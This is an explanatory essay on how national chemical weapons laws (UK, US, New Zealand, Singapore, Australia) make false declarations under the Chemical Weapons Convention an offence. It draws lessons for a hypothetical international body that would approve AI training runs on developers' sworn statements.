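# National laws that make false declarations under international regimes a crime, and what they imply for an international AI body

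## Why does it take a national law to punish a false declaration made to an international body?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, verifies that the treaty's member states comply. Many chemicals that could be used in weapons are also used in ordinary products, so the OPCW has to monitor civilian industry as well as armies. It does so largely through declarations, meaning information that the treaty, or a national law under it, requires a state, company or person to report. Much of that information comes from private companies.

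A declaration is false if it is untrue or misleading, including by leaving out something the company had to report. The OPCW has inspectors but no prosecutors or criminal court, and the Chemical Weapons Convention places its duties on governments. In its account of how countries carry out the convention, the OPCW explains that violations must be punishable at the national level. A plant manager who lies on a form therefore risks a conviction only in a country whose legislature has made that lie a crime.

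### One declaration, from the plant to The Hague

Suppose a plant in England used 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical last year. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, roughly by their relevance to chemical warfare and the extent of their commercial use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and their ingredients that have limited commercial use and could serve as weapons. The plant's chemical is in part B, which has the highest reporting thresholds of the schedule's three groups.

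The plant reports to its country's National Authority, the government office that collects companies' declarations and deals with the OPCW. Every member state must have one, but the OPCW lets each state decide what form it takes, and a country with hardly any chemical industry may give the job to one or two people in a ministry. In the UK the office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which describes its work in *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*. The office gathers information from companies, universities and other users of certain toxic chemicals, declares it to the OPCW, and helps the OPCW inspect British sites.

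The authority starts by serving a legal notice on the plant's operator. Under the same department's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), a site must make a full declaration once it has produced, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne of a part B chemical in the year. The threshold is 100 kg for part A chemicals, and only 1 kg for a few of them. The operator fills in an online form about the site, each plant on it, the quantities of the chemical, the countries it came from or went to, and the suppliers and customers. A site below the threshold sends only basic quantities, which the authority merges into a national total. British law binds the operator at this step. Section 22 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the responsible minister demand the information, and makes it an offence to ignore the notice without reasonable excuse or to knowingly answer it with a false statement.

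The government then compiles the national declaration. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US government posts on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member state to submit its national totals and plant declarations within 90 days of the end of the year. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention works to a deadline of 31 March, the ninetieth day of an ordinary year. Plans for the coming year are due at least 60 days before that year begins. These duties fall on the state alone, so an operator breaks no law when the British government files late, and the OPCW has no claim against an operator who files late.

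Once the OPCW has the declaration, it can check it by inspecting the site. Routine inspections of Schedule 2 sites begin at ten times the reporting threshold. For the plant's chemical, that means 10 tonnes in any of the last three years or planned for the next one. The OPCW gives the state at least 48 hours' notice, and the National Authority telephones the company. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, warns that the inspectors arrive with little if any knowledge of the site and its processes, because companies do not declare that information. British officials escort them throughout. After touring the plant, the inspectors use its records to draw up a mass balance, which compares the amounts the site made, bought and imported with the amounts it used, sold, exported and threw away.

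A mass balance done during a routine inspection should expose an operator who used 12 tonnes and declared 9. But declaring 9 tonnes puts the plant below the 10-tonne threshold, and if its figures for the other years are also below it, the plant will have no routine inspection for that chemical. The convention allows any member state to request a challenge inspection of any site in another, declared or not, but no state had requested or received one when the authority wrote its guide.

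Even the inspectors' right to enter a site depends on national law. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* the minister issues an authorisation for each inspection, and anyone who wilfully obstructs the team commits an offence. The inspectors' report goes to the National Authority and to the OPCW's Director-General. In the worst case it records an "uncertainty", for instance because the site withheld its records and the inspectors could not complete the mass balance. The UK authority says that other member states will then suspect the UK of breaching the convention, which is a matter of international law. It says the site itself will also be open to prosecution under the 1996 Act, which is part of British criminal law.

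### Two kinds of liability

International lawyers call the first kind state responsibility. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, sets two conditions for it. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. The articles cover only states, and the Commission expressly left aside the responsibility of international organisations and other non-state entities.

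An operator's lie usually does not meet the condition of attribution. In its commentary on the articles, which is in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the commission treats the conduct of private persons as generally not attributable to the state unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If the government told the plant to report 9 tonnes, the lie would therefore be attributable to the state. Without such an order the position is less clear, because the false figure came from the operator but a government office put it in the national declaration, and filing that declaration is an act of the state. Whether an honest government breaches the treaty by passing on a figure it had no reason to doubt depends on exactly what the treaty requires of it, but the answer makes no difference to the operator.

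A state can also be at fault for failing to act. The International Law Commission's *State responsibility* records a draft article proposed by Roberto Ago, who led the commission's early work on the subject. Under the draft, a private person's conduct would not count as an act of the state, but the failure of state organs to prevent or punish that conduct, where they ought to have done so, still could. The draft is part of the history of the articles, not a binding rule. By Ago's reasoning, a government that never made false declarations a crime might have to answer to other governments for that failure, but the person who lied would still go unpunished.

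Criminal liability applies to a person, or a legal person such as a company, whom a state prosecutes in its own courts. The prosecution must prove an offence, and a conviction leads to a fine or a prison sentence. Even within Britain, the 1996 Act separates criminal liability from the liability of the state. The Crown, meaning the British government here, cannot be criminally liable under the Act, and a court can only declare its conduct unlawful. Individual civil servants can still commit the offences. So can directors and managers, if their company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

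### Why a court cannot simply apply the treaty

Even if a state has ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, that may not be enough for a prosecutor to charge a plant that declared false figures. In *Bond v. United States*, a criminal case under the American chemical weapons statute, the US Supreme Court described the convention as "not self-executing", which means that it creates obligations only for the states that joined it and that American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law. A national law that carries out a state's duties under a treaty is called implementing legislation. If it makes conduct a crime and sets the punishment, it is also penal legislation.

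Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention also supports this, since it obliges each member state to adopt the necessary measures in accordance with its own constitutional processes (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, a 2013 Opinio Juris commentary on the Bond case, cites that clause in explaining why the convention is non-self-executing in US law.

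Bond was not about declarations, but it shows why the wording of the national law matters, since a state can join a treaty, pass a law and still find that the law does not cover what a defendant did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court ruled that Congress had not meant the statute to apply to Mrs Bond's conduct, and that the convention did not require so broad a criminal law. Three justices would have gone further and denied that the treaty power gave the federal government the authority to punish her at all.

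Even where a constitution makes a ratified treaty part of domestic law without a separate statute, a court could not use the convention alone to punish a company that misreports its tonnage. The convention places the duty to declare on "each State Party", so the company has not broken it, and it sets no sentence that a judge could impose. A national law has to turn the state's duty into a duty of the company. In the United States, an Act of 1998 did this by authorising the government to require declarations from the chemical industry and access for inspectors, as the Department of Commerce noted when it proposed its own rules under the Act.

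### The seven parts of the offence

A law against false declarations has to settle seven points, and a gap in any of them can let a liar go free.

A national law against false declarations must also create a duty to declare, because an answer can't be punished as false unless someone had the right to ask for it. In Britain the duty arises when the minister serves a notice. Canada requires no notice. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995), everyone who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a Schedule 2 chemical must supply the information that the regulations prescribe.

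There must also be a statement that is "false or misleading", the words both countries use. The word "misleading" matters when every figure on a form is correct but the form leaves out one of the site's three plants.

A false statement is material if it could have affected the decision it was made for. Declaring 9 tonnes instead of 12 is plainly material, because the figure determines whether inspectors may come, while a misspelt address hardly ever is. Neither the British nor the Canadian offence explicitly requires materiality, but the OPCW's inspectors draw a similar line in practice. They note a wrong site name or owner as a minor discrepancy for the company to correct in its next declaration, and they open a formal issue when they find an undeclared plant or a considerably inaccurate production figure.

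The mental element is what the accused must have known or intended. Britain and Canada require that the person made the statement "knowingly", so a clerk who misreads a delivery note does not commit this kind of offence. The U.S. Code prohibits "willfully" failing or refusing to submit reports required by the chemical weapons legislation.

The law must also specify who has to receive the false statement. A British operator commits the section 22 offence by lying to the British government in answer to a minister's notice. The OPCW receives the same figure a few weeks later, but the offence does not depend on that. Canada also punishes false statements made to an international inspector during an inspection.

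Jurisdiction determines which country's courts can try a case and whether they can try acts committed abroad. The 1996 Act, as Parliament passed it, extends its ban on chemical weapons to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world, but does not do the same for false statements. It is therefore arguable whether the Act covers a manager who signs a false declaration in another country. Canada's law treats any offence under it that a citizen or permanent resident commits abroad as if it had happened in Canada.

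A knowingly false answer to a British notice carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The Canadian maximum is five years in prison, a $500,000 fine, or both. In Britain, a company that never answers the notice faces only a fine, a lighter penalty than for lying, although the authority will notice a missing form far sooner than a wrong number.

### What an AI body would depend on

Suppose states set up an international body to approve training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, would apply with statements about the computing power it planned to use, the results of its safety tests and how it would protect the finished model from theft. The body would have to rely on those statements, and only the developer would hold the facts behind most of them. A chemical inspector can count drums and check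 a seller's invoices against the buyer's records, but a bad test result that a developer leaves out of its application may not be recorded anywhere outside the company.

The 1996 Act requires a licence to work with the chemicals in Schedule 1, the most dangerous group, and a person who knowingly makes a false or misleading statement to obtain one faces up to two years in prison. But that person lies to a British minister, who issues the licence under British law, and a British court can try the case. An AI body with powers like the OPCW's would grant the approval itself and then have to rely on a state to prosecute the lie. That state would need a law that covers statements made to the body, or to a national office that collects them on its behalf, and that applies to the developer's staff wherever they sign the application.

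## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention oblige states to make a crime?

Article VII(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state, or "State Party", to adopt the measures it needs to implement its obligations. It then sets out three specific duties. Under paragraph 1(a), a state must prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons from undertaking "any activity prohibited to a State Party under this Convention" on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction, and must enact penal legislation against such activity. Paragraph 1(b) bars the state from permitting such activity in any place under its control, which includes military bases abroad and occupied territory, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Paragraph 1(c) requires the state to extend its penal legislation to its nationals wherever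 they act.

All three specific duties depend on what the convention prohibits states from doing. Most of the prohibitions are in Article I, which bans chemical weapons and forbids states to help anyone else break the ban. According to the US analysis, paragraph 1 of Article VII is meant to extend "primarily the Article I prohibitions" to private individuals and companies.

The OPCW reads the phrase a little more widely. In *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a paper for the member states, the OPCW's Director-General wrote that the phrase relates "first and foremost - but not exclusively" to Article I. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) identifies other activities that need penal sanctions, including producing or using Schedule 1 chemicals in countries outside the convention, trading Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries, and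 exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to them without an assurance that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes. Everything on that list is something a person does with chemicals, and the list does not include sending a ministry a false figure.

### Acts committed abroad

Paragraph 1(a) names natural and legal persons, while paragraph 1(c) names only "natural persons, possessing its nationality". The convention therefore obliges a state to be able to prosecute its citizens, but not its companies, for making chemical weapons abroad. The OPCW reads the clause the same way. Its Director-General wrote in 1998 that the clause concerns natural persons "as distinct from legal persons", and the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), a yearly review of national laws, also mentions only natural persons. A government brief to the Hong Kong Legislative Council cited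 the clause to explain why a chemical weapons bill had to cover acts outside Hong Kong by Chinese nationals who are permanent residents.

Paragraph 1(a) obliges each member state to have a law under which it can prosecute a company that makes a nerve agent on its territory, even if the company is based in another member state. If the plant is in a country that never joined the convention, no state has a treaty duty to be able to punish the company, although the company's home state must still be able to prosecute its own nationals on the staff. States can choose to do more. Britain can prosecute its own companies for such acts abroad, and the OPCW noted in 1998 that Sweden lets its courts try crimes against the convention wherever they happen and whatever the offender's nationality.

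Paragraph 1(c) requires a state to extend to its nationals abroad only the penal laws it enacts under paragraph 1(a). If false declarations fall outside 1(a), a state that punishes them at home has no treaty duty to punish its nationals for making them abroad.

### Is a false declaration a prohibited activity?

The English plant in the earlier example bought and used its Schedule 2 chemical lawfully and has not made a weapon. The only thing wrong is that it declared 9 tonnes when it had used 12. The state must report that figure to the OPCW under Article VI, paragraph 8, which the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes in its opening lines.

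The wording of Article VII makes it hard to read paragraph 1(a) as covering the plant. One could argue that a government that knowingly files a false declaration breaches Article VI, so the convention in a sense prohibits states from making false declarations, and 1(a) therefore obliges them to make it a crime for companies to do the same. But the opening sentence of Article VII refers to a state's "obligations", while 1(a) refers to prohibited "activity". If every breach of an obligation were a prohibited activity, the two terms would mean the same thing, and a state would need penal legislation against late filing or failing to appoint a National Authority. The OPCW's 2012 list of activities that need penal sanctions contains nothing of the kind.

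A lie does come under paragraph 1(a) when it assists an activity that the convention prohibits. Article I forbids a state to assist anyone, "in any way", with a banned activity. If a manager declares only 9 of his 12 tonnes because he knows that the other 3 are going to a weapons programme, he is assisting that programme, and the state must have a penal law that covers him.

Shipments of Schedule 1 chemicals are a harder case because a state must notify the OPCW before they take place. The OPCW's *National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators, includes transferring these chemicals "without prior notification" among the acts that national law must prohibit. A company that gives false details for the notification and then ships has arguably shipped without one. But the OPCW's 2025 review treats these notifications as part of the reporting rules, for which it does not ask for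 penal sanctions. The OPCW's documents therefore leave it unclear whether a state must punish a missing notification under penal law, let alone a false one.

An AI treaty that borrowed the wording of paragraph 1(a) would have the same gap. States would have to make it a crime for a company to carry out a banned training run, but they would have no clear duty to make it a crime to lie in an application for a permitted one.

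### The general duty to implement

The opening sentence of Article VII offers a better argument because it covers all of a state's obligations, including the duty to file declarations. The Verification Annex requires figures on what each plant made, processed or consumed. Only the companies have those figures, so a government that can't compel them to answer can't meet that obligation. Article VI, paragraph 2, also supports the argument, since it obliges each state to adopt the measures necessary to ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and to submit the listed chemicals and the plants that handle them to verification. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis notes that this duty complements the one in Article VII.

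Nicholas Sims, an international relations scholar at the London School of Economics, made a similar case shortly before the first conference to review the convention. In *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Sims (2003) argued that national legislation must oblige people to give the National Authority the information that it passes to the OPCW, and must provide for the detection, prosecution and punishment of offenders. He wrote that "prohibition without enforcement is not enough", and based the demand for enforcement on paragraph 1(b). In his view, a state that must "not permit" an activity has to take active steps against it, a standard as strict as the Biological Weapons Convention's requirement to "prohibit and prevent".

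His argument from paragraph 1(b) supports vigorous enforcement of the weapons ban, but it does not cover the plant's false tonnage, because 1(b) again concerns only activity prohibited to a state. The opening sentence is enough to support what he wrote about information. If a company can ignore the National Authority's form or fill it with invented numbers without penalty, its government has not adopted the measures necessary to file a true declaration.

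The general duty leaves the choice of measures to the state, though. A 1998 OPCW survey of the laws that members had sent in sorted their topics into two groups. It described prohibitions, penal provisions and extraterritorial application as measures that Article VII, paragraph 1, requires. It put declaration obligations, access to facilities and about a dozen other topics under "other measures enacted by States Parties". A state might not need specific legislation on these if its legal system already guaranteed the same effect, because "compliance can only be measured by effect". On this approach, a government could rely on a general offence of lying to public officials instead of writing a new one for chemical declarations. But a strict statute would not be enough if companies kept filing false figures and nobody acted.

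### Does the sanction have to be criminal?

The criteria that the OPCW uses to judge national laws, which member states agreed on in 2013, go further than the treaty text because they mention a sanction for breaking reporting rules. The initial measures, the minimum legislation for every member, include a control regime for scheduled chemicals, which the OPCW bases on Article VI, paragraph 2. In its 2025 review, the OPCW explains that the law must enable the state to report imports and exports of these chemicals, and that "a sanction is applicable" when natural or legal persons do not comply. It repeats this phrase for each of the three schedules, but for the prohibitions under Article VII it writes that "penal sanctions are applicable".

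The change of wording looks deliberate. A state that punishes a false import figure with an administrative fine, which an official imposes without a criminal trial, would satisfy the criterion. The criteria are even less exact about the consumption figure in the 12-tonne example, which falls under the additional measures for states with declarable plants. For these measures, the review requires a law that lets the state fulfil its reporting duties, but that passage does not mention a sanction. In 2012 the OPCW counted penalties as part of the declaration rules for scheduled chemicals, so it probably still expects some penalty for false production and consumption figures.

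Even the word "penal" may not mean criminal. The OPCW's Director-General wrote in a 1998 paper, "Penal legislation may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions", and noted that some states had attached administrative sanctions to minor offences. He almost certainly did not mean that a fine was enough for making nerve agent, because in the same paper he quoted earlier advice that penalties for the basic violations should be severe enough to deter, and mentioned life imprisonment for the worst. But if a state may use administrative sanctions for part of its penal legislation, it is difficult to argue that the looser word "sanction" requires a criminal trial.

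The criteria also have limited legal force. The OPCW's staff use them to classify countries' laws, relying mostly on information from the governments themselves. The OPCW's legal office says in the notice at the front of the *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) that the only authentic legal reference is the convention and the decisions of the organisation's policy-making organs.

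The convention therefore does not, in general, require states to make false declarations a crime. Paragraph 1(a) requires this only for a lie that assists a prohibited activity, though its application to Schedule 1 shipments is uncertain. The general duty and Article VI require a state to compel companies to report truthfully and to attach some consequence to a breach. A state whose fines produced accurate declarations could point to them to answer the argument that a criminal offence is "necessary" because only the threat of prison makes managers honest.

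### What the OPCW suggests to legislators

The OPCW's guidance for governments that want to go beyond the minimum is not very clear about false declarations. The 1998 paper lists conduct that "some States Parties deemed it necessary to sanction" in addition to the Article I prohibitions. False declarations appear on the list once, as a way of preventing the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles, and the paper ties them to Articles III and IV, which concern the weapons that a state declares and has to destroy. The list does not mention false yearly figures from chemical companies, which come under Article VI.

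The same paper gives more attention to obstruction. Some states had laws penalizing grave violations of the rules that implement the convention, such as refusing access to a site, disabling monitoring instruments, or damaging seals and samples. A company's lie could also be a grave violation, but the OPCW did not give that as an example.

The OPCW's checklist for legislators includes mandatory reporting by natural and legal persons to the National Authority, and an obligation on plant staff to support inspections. Its items on penalties concern chemical weapons and the prohibitions on scheduled chemicals, so a parliament could enact everything on the checklist without making false declarations an offence.

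The 2010 kit comes closest to supplying one. Its sample clauses for a national law leave drafters to fill in the length of imprisonment, the size of the fine and the mental element, for which the kit suggests words such as "knowingly" or "recklessly". Clause 6.11 makes it an offence to obstruct verification or enforcement, but a site owner who merely withholds consent to an inspection commits no offence until the authorities have obtained a search warrant. Clause 6.12 makes it an offence to fail to comply with the licensing or declaration regime, its record-keeping rules, or "any other requirement to provide information". Another clause obliges the people at an inspected site to give inspectors all the relevant information they request, so 6.12 would also cover an operator who refused to answer them.

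Clause 6.12 does not mention false statements. The drafters added a footnote explaining that, "while not explicitly mentioned", the provision covers false or misleading information. That works as long as a country's judges agree. If a legislature copies the clause without the footnote, and a plant then submits a complete form on time with a false tonnage, its lawyer could argue that the plant complied with the declaration regime because it declared. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the regulations, and the kit's clause on what those regulations should contain covers the activities to declare, the procedure and the supporting documents, but not accuracy.

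Some countries have closed this gap in their own laws. Australia's Act (Australian Government, 2014) and Kiribati's Act (Government of Kiribati, 2006) each have a separate section on false or misleading statements and documents.

Clause 6.12 also covers very different conduct with one offence. A clerk who forgets to keep a record and a director who invents a year's figures both fail to comply with the regime. The OPCW recognises this in another footnote and suggests that states provide a wide range of penalties.

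The kit asks for more than the treaty does on acts committed abroad. Clause 6.15 treats a national who commits any offence under the law while abroad as if he had committed it at home. This includes breaches of the declaration regime, so a manager who signed a false declaration while travelling could not escape liability because he was abroad. The clause applies only to natural persons, although the kit advises states to make sure that "person" in the offences themselves includes companies. The kit's notice describes all these clauses as illustrations and says that the OPCW does not intend them as model provisions.

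### Help from other states

Paragraph 2 of Article VII obliges member states to cooperate and to give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance" in carrying out paragraph 1. A false declaration may leave evidence in several countries. For example, a foreign supplier's invoices may show 12 tonnes where the buyer declared 9. Since paragraph 1 includes the general duty to implement the Convention, paragraph 2 arguably covers a request for those invoices even when the false declaration is not itself an activity the Convention prohibits.

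The convention does not specify what legal help states must give each other or how, so in practice governments rely on their existing treaties. The help available under those treaties depends partly on whether a false declaration is a criminal or an administrative offence. Many states assist a foreign prosecution only if the conduct is punishable in both countries, a condition known as double criminality. The OPCW noted in 1998 that mutual assistance was less developed in administrative matters than in civil or criminal ones, and that the Hague convention on taking evidence abroad accepts requests only from judicial authorities. A country that punishes false figures only with administrative fines may therefore be unable to get a foreign supplier's invoices. Without a treaty, it would have to ask through diplomatic channels, which are slow and can't compel anyone to testify.

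The Director-General suggested two remedies. States could authorise their courts to cooperate directly with foreign courts in cases under the convention, as Switzerland and, to a limited extent, the United Kingdom had done. Or they could negotiate a protocol that set out the forms of assistance and limited the grounds for refusing it. He thought a protocol would be harder to draft but perhaps the most expedient option in the longer term.

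He also believed that the OPCW could ask a member state to prosecute an alleged offence and that the state would have to respond, though he did not claim that it would have to bring charges. He based this on the first two paragraphs of Article VII. He was writing about offences that the convention prohibits, so the OPCW would have a much weaker claim to an answer if it asked a state to prosecute a company for an ordinary false declaration.

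## How do national chemical weapons laws define the offence of a false declaration?

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves each state to decide how to punish a company that misreports its chemicals, and even states with similar legal systems have decided differently. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore each made false statements an offence in the law that implements the convention. The United States made it an offence to withhold a report, but for false reports it relies on an older, more general law against lying to the federal government.

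The British offence is in the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* and Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* define it in almost identical words, and Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* has its own version in section 80. The American legislation is the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The general American crime of making false statements is in section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes (cited as 18 U.S.C. 1001). All five countries inherited English common law, so patterns among them may not extend to Germany or China, whose laws also appear in the OPCW's compendium of national legislation.

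| Law | Who must declare | Mental element | Materiality | Addressee | Companies, directors and acts abroad | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1996 Act | Anyone who receives a minister's notice | Knowingly | No requirement | The minister who served the notice | Companies; directors through consent, connivance or neglect; acts abroad only for the weapons ban | Two years, a fine, or both |
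| United States, 1998 Act | Anyone in the country who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a listed chemical | Willful failure or refusal | No requirement | The US government | Companies located in the country; acts abroad only for the weapons ban | One year, a fine, or both, for a missing report |
| United States, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Creates no duty to declare | Knowingly and willfully | Required | Any branch of the federal government | Companies and individuals; no clause on acts abroad | Five years, a fine, or both |
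| Australia, 1994 Act as passed | Operators of facilities above set thresholds | Set in section 80 | Set in section 80 | The Director of the Chemical Weapons Convention Office | Companies, through directors, employees and agents; citizens abroad for every offence | Set in section 80 |
| New Zealand, 1996 Act as reprinted in 2012 | Anyone who produces, acquires, keeps, transfers or uses the chemicals | Knowing or reckless | "Material particular" | None needed: any document prepared under the reporting rules | Companies; acts abroad only for weapons and chemical-control offences | One year or NZ$100,000 |
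| Singapore, 2000 Act as revised in 2020 | Anyone who uses, develops, produces, acquires, keeps or transfers the chemicals | Knowing or reckless | "Material particular" | None needed: any document prepared under the reporting rules | Companies; acts abroad only for weapons and confidentiality offences | Two years, S$10,000, or both |

### Britain: a false answer to a notice

The minister may serve a section 22 notice on anyone, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the government needs, or will need, the information for the convention. The notice must specify the information, the form of the answer and a reasonable deadline. A person convicted of giving a false answer faces up to two years in prison after a jury trial, but at most a fine in a magistrates' court.

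An operator who volunteers a false figure by telephone before receiving a notice does not commit the offence, because the offence depends on the notice. So that the government knows whom to ask, section 23 lets the minister make regulations requiring people of a given description to identify themselves, provided the minister is likely to want to serve them with a section 22 notice. A knowingly false reply under these regulations carries the same two years. The OPCW's compendium lists the British Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996, whose title fits this power.

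Parliament used the same offence in two other places in the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. Section 21 applies it to information that the minister demands from a person whom there are grounds to suspect of an offence under the Act, to help establish whether the suspicion is right. Section 17, in the part of the Act on premises for producing chemical weapons, applies it to answers to notices under section 12. A person who holds equipment named in such a notice also commits an offence by giving it up, altering it or using it before a specified date without a reasonable excuse.

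Under section 17, that person faces only a fine for using the equipment but up to two years in prison for lying in answer to the notice. Sections 21 and 22 also punish failing to answer only with a fine. This lighter penalty gives a company with something to hide a reason not to answer, although officials notice a missing answer sooner than a false one. The Act sets no upper limit on the fine after a jury trial, so its size would depend heavily on the judge.

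The minister can order a person to keep records as well as to supply information, but the false-statement offence in section 22 applies only to answers to a demand for information. An operator who keeps a falsified log has probably failed to comply with the record-keeping notice, which is punishable by a fine. If the operator later copies the false figure into an answer, the two-year offence applies.

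### New Zealand and Singapore: documents, omissions and recklessness

Section 15 of New Zealand's Act and section 14 of Singapore's apply to any document prepared under the reporting part of the Act. A person commits an offence by making a statement in such a document, or omitting something from it, if they know that this makes the document false or misleading "in a material particular" or are reckless about whether it does. Both countries require people who handle the listed chemicals to keep records as well as send in reports, so a false entry in a plant's own log is an offence even if no official ever reads it. A spoken lie to an official is outside these sections because it is not in a document.

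The laws in New Zealand and Singapore mention omissions, so when a form leaves out a plant, prosecutors there can charge the omission itself. A British prosecutor has to persuade the court that the form as a whole was misleading, which the defendant could dispute.

Recklessness broadly means seeing a risk and taking it anyway without good reason. A manager who suspects that the production figures are wrong and signs them without checking can be guilty in New Zealand and Singapore. In Britain the prosecution would have to prove that the manager knew they were wrong. For an AI body, whether the offence covers recklessness could determine whether a developer commits a crime by submitting safety-test results that its staff had warned were incomplete.

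New Zealand sets the same maximum penalty, a year in prison or a fine of NZ$100,000, for a false report and for no report at all. Singapore punishes a false document more heavily, with up to two years in prison and a fine of up to S$10,000. Failing to supply the information without reasonable cause carries at most six months and S$6,000. Managers therefore face the greater threat in Singapore, where the prison term for a false declaration is longer, and companies face it in New Zealand, where the fine is larger.

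New Zealand also makes it an offence to wilfully deceive an international inspector, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison or a fine of NZ$20,000. A manager who gives the same false tonnage to the government in a written declaration and to an OPCW inspector in person therefore faces half the maximum prison term and a fifth of the maximum fine for lying to the inspector.

A false declaration that conceals a weapons programme can lead to a far heavier sentence under the main weapons offences. New Zealand's section 6 makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly assist anyone, "in any way", in activity that the convention prohibits to states, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Australia's 1994 Act has almost the same wording and the same maximum. Singapore requires that the person knowingly assisted. To convict under these offences, the prosecution would have to prove the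 weapons programme as well as the false declaration, which is much harder.

### The United States: a missing report

The American Act requires the State Department, which serves as the National Authority, to ensure that regulations are in place. These must require each person in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical covered by the convention to keep records and submit reports. The Department of Commerce writes the regulations, and its Bureau of Industry and Security collects the declarations. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) rule also lets the bureau ask any company whether it is complying, and companies subject to the regulations must reply by the deadline in the request.

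In the United States, section 6745 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to willfully fail or refuse to keep a required record, submit a required report, or give access to certain records. Section 6761 sets a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each of these violations. The civil penalty for obstructing an inspection is up to $25,000, and each day of obstruction counts as a separate violation. Anyone who knowingly commits either kind of violation also faces criminal penalties of a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

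The civil penalty amounts in the statute are out of date. By August 2026, the State Department's rule had raised them to $9,624 and $48,119, according to *Subpart C—Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The Commerce Department's parallel rule, the eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*, still showed the original amounts on that date. The State Department issues the penalty orders, so a company should expect the higher amounts to apply.

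The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719* sets out how the departments divide the work. The bureau investigates and negotiates settlements, and it asks the Secretary of State to issue a formal notice of violation. The company may then demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases for government agencies. The government only has to show that the violation more likely than not occurred, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. In setting the penalty, the judge considers the company's culpability, any earlier violations and whether it had an internal compliance programme. A settlement ends only the civil case, because the Attorney General decides whether to prosecute.

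None of these provisions mentions a false report. A prosecutor could argue that submitting one is an offence anyway, because the statute requires reports submitted "in accordance with" the Act and its regulations. On that argument, a company that submits a form with an invented tonnage has failed to submit the report the law requires.

I find the argument weak, because "fail or refuse" describes not doing something, and American laws that punish false statements usually mention them explicitly. The export-control statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, forbids any "false or misleading representation, statement, or certification" to the Commerce Department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018) covers both a person who knowingly fails to file export information and one who knowingly files false information. If failing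 to file already included filing falsely, the second half of that rule would be unnecessary. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and in *Bond* the Supreme Court refused to read another part of the same 1998 Act broadly. The Act is therefore best read as punishing missing reports and leaving false ones to other laws.

 

### The United States: the general crime of false statements

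Section 1001 covers that gap. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant knowingly and willfully made a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The statement need not be under oath. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device" and using a document that the defendant knows contains a materially false entry. A declaration to the Commerce Department falls within the executive branch's jurisdiction, but it is a separate question whether a lie told only to an OPCW inspector does.

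In the United States, lying to the Bureau of Industry and Security carries a maximum of five years in prison. The general limit on fines for crimes this serious, according to a footnote in the bureau's rules, is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, or more if the gain or loss was large enough. A company that lies to the bureau therefore risks a much heavier punishment than one that sends it nothing. The same is true in Britain, but in the United States the difference results from two unconnected statutes.

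A general crime applies to every form, letter and conversation, so Congress did not have to foresee each way of lying about chemicals. But the prosecution must prove that the false statement was material, which a British prosecutor does not have to do. A chemical company that reads only the Commerce Department's list of violations will also find no warning about false figures.

### Companies, directors and acts abroad

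When an offence requires knowledge, the law has to settle whose knowledge counts as a company's. Under section 9 of Australia's Act, the prosecution can prove a company's state of mind by showing that a director, employee or agent engaged in the conduct within their actual or apparent authority and had the required state of mind. The Act then treats the conduct as the company's own, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to avoid it. If an environmental manager invents a figure, the company is liable unless it can show, for example, that it checked declarations against batch records.

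The wording appears to require that the same person acted and knew. Suppose an engineer knows that the plant processed 3 tonnes, and a director who has never spoken to the engineer signs a form that gives a lower figure. The section does not combine the engineer's knowledge with the director's signature to make an offence, so prosecutors would have to find out who supplied the number.

British law also extends liability from the company to its managers. The rule on directors covers neglect, so a court can convict a director for carelessness even though the company's own offence requires knowledge.

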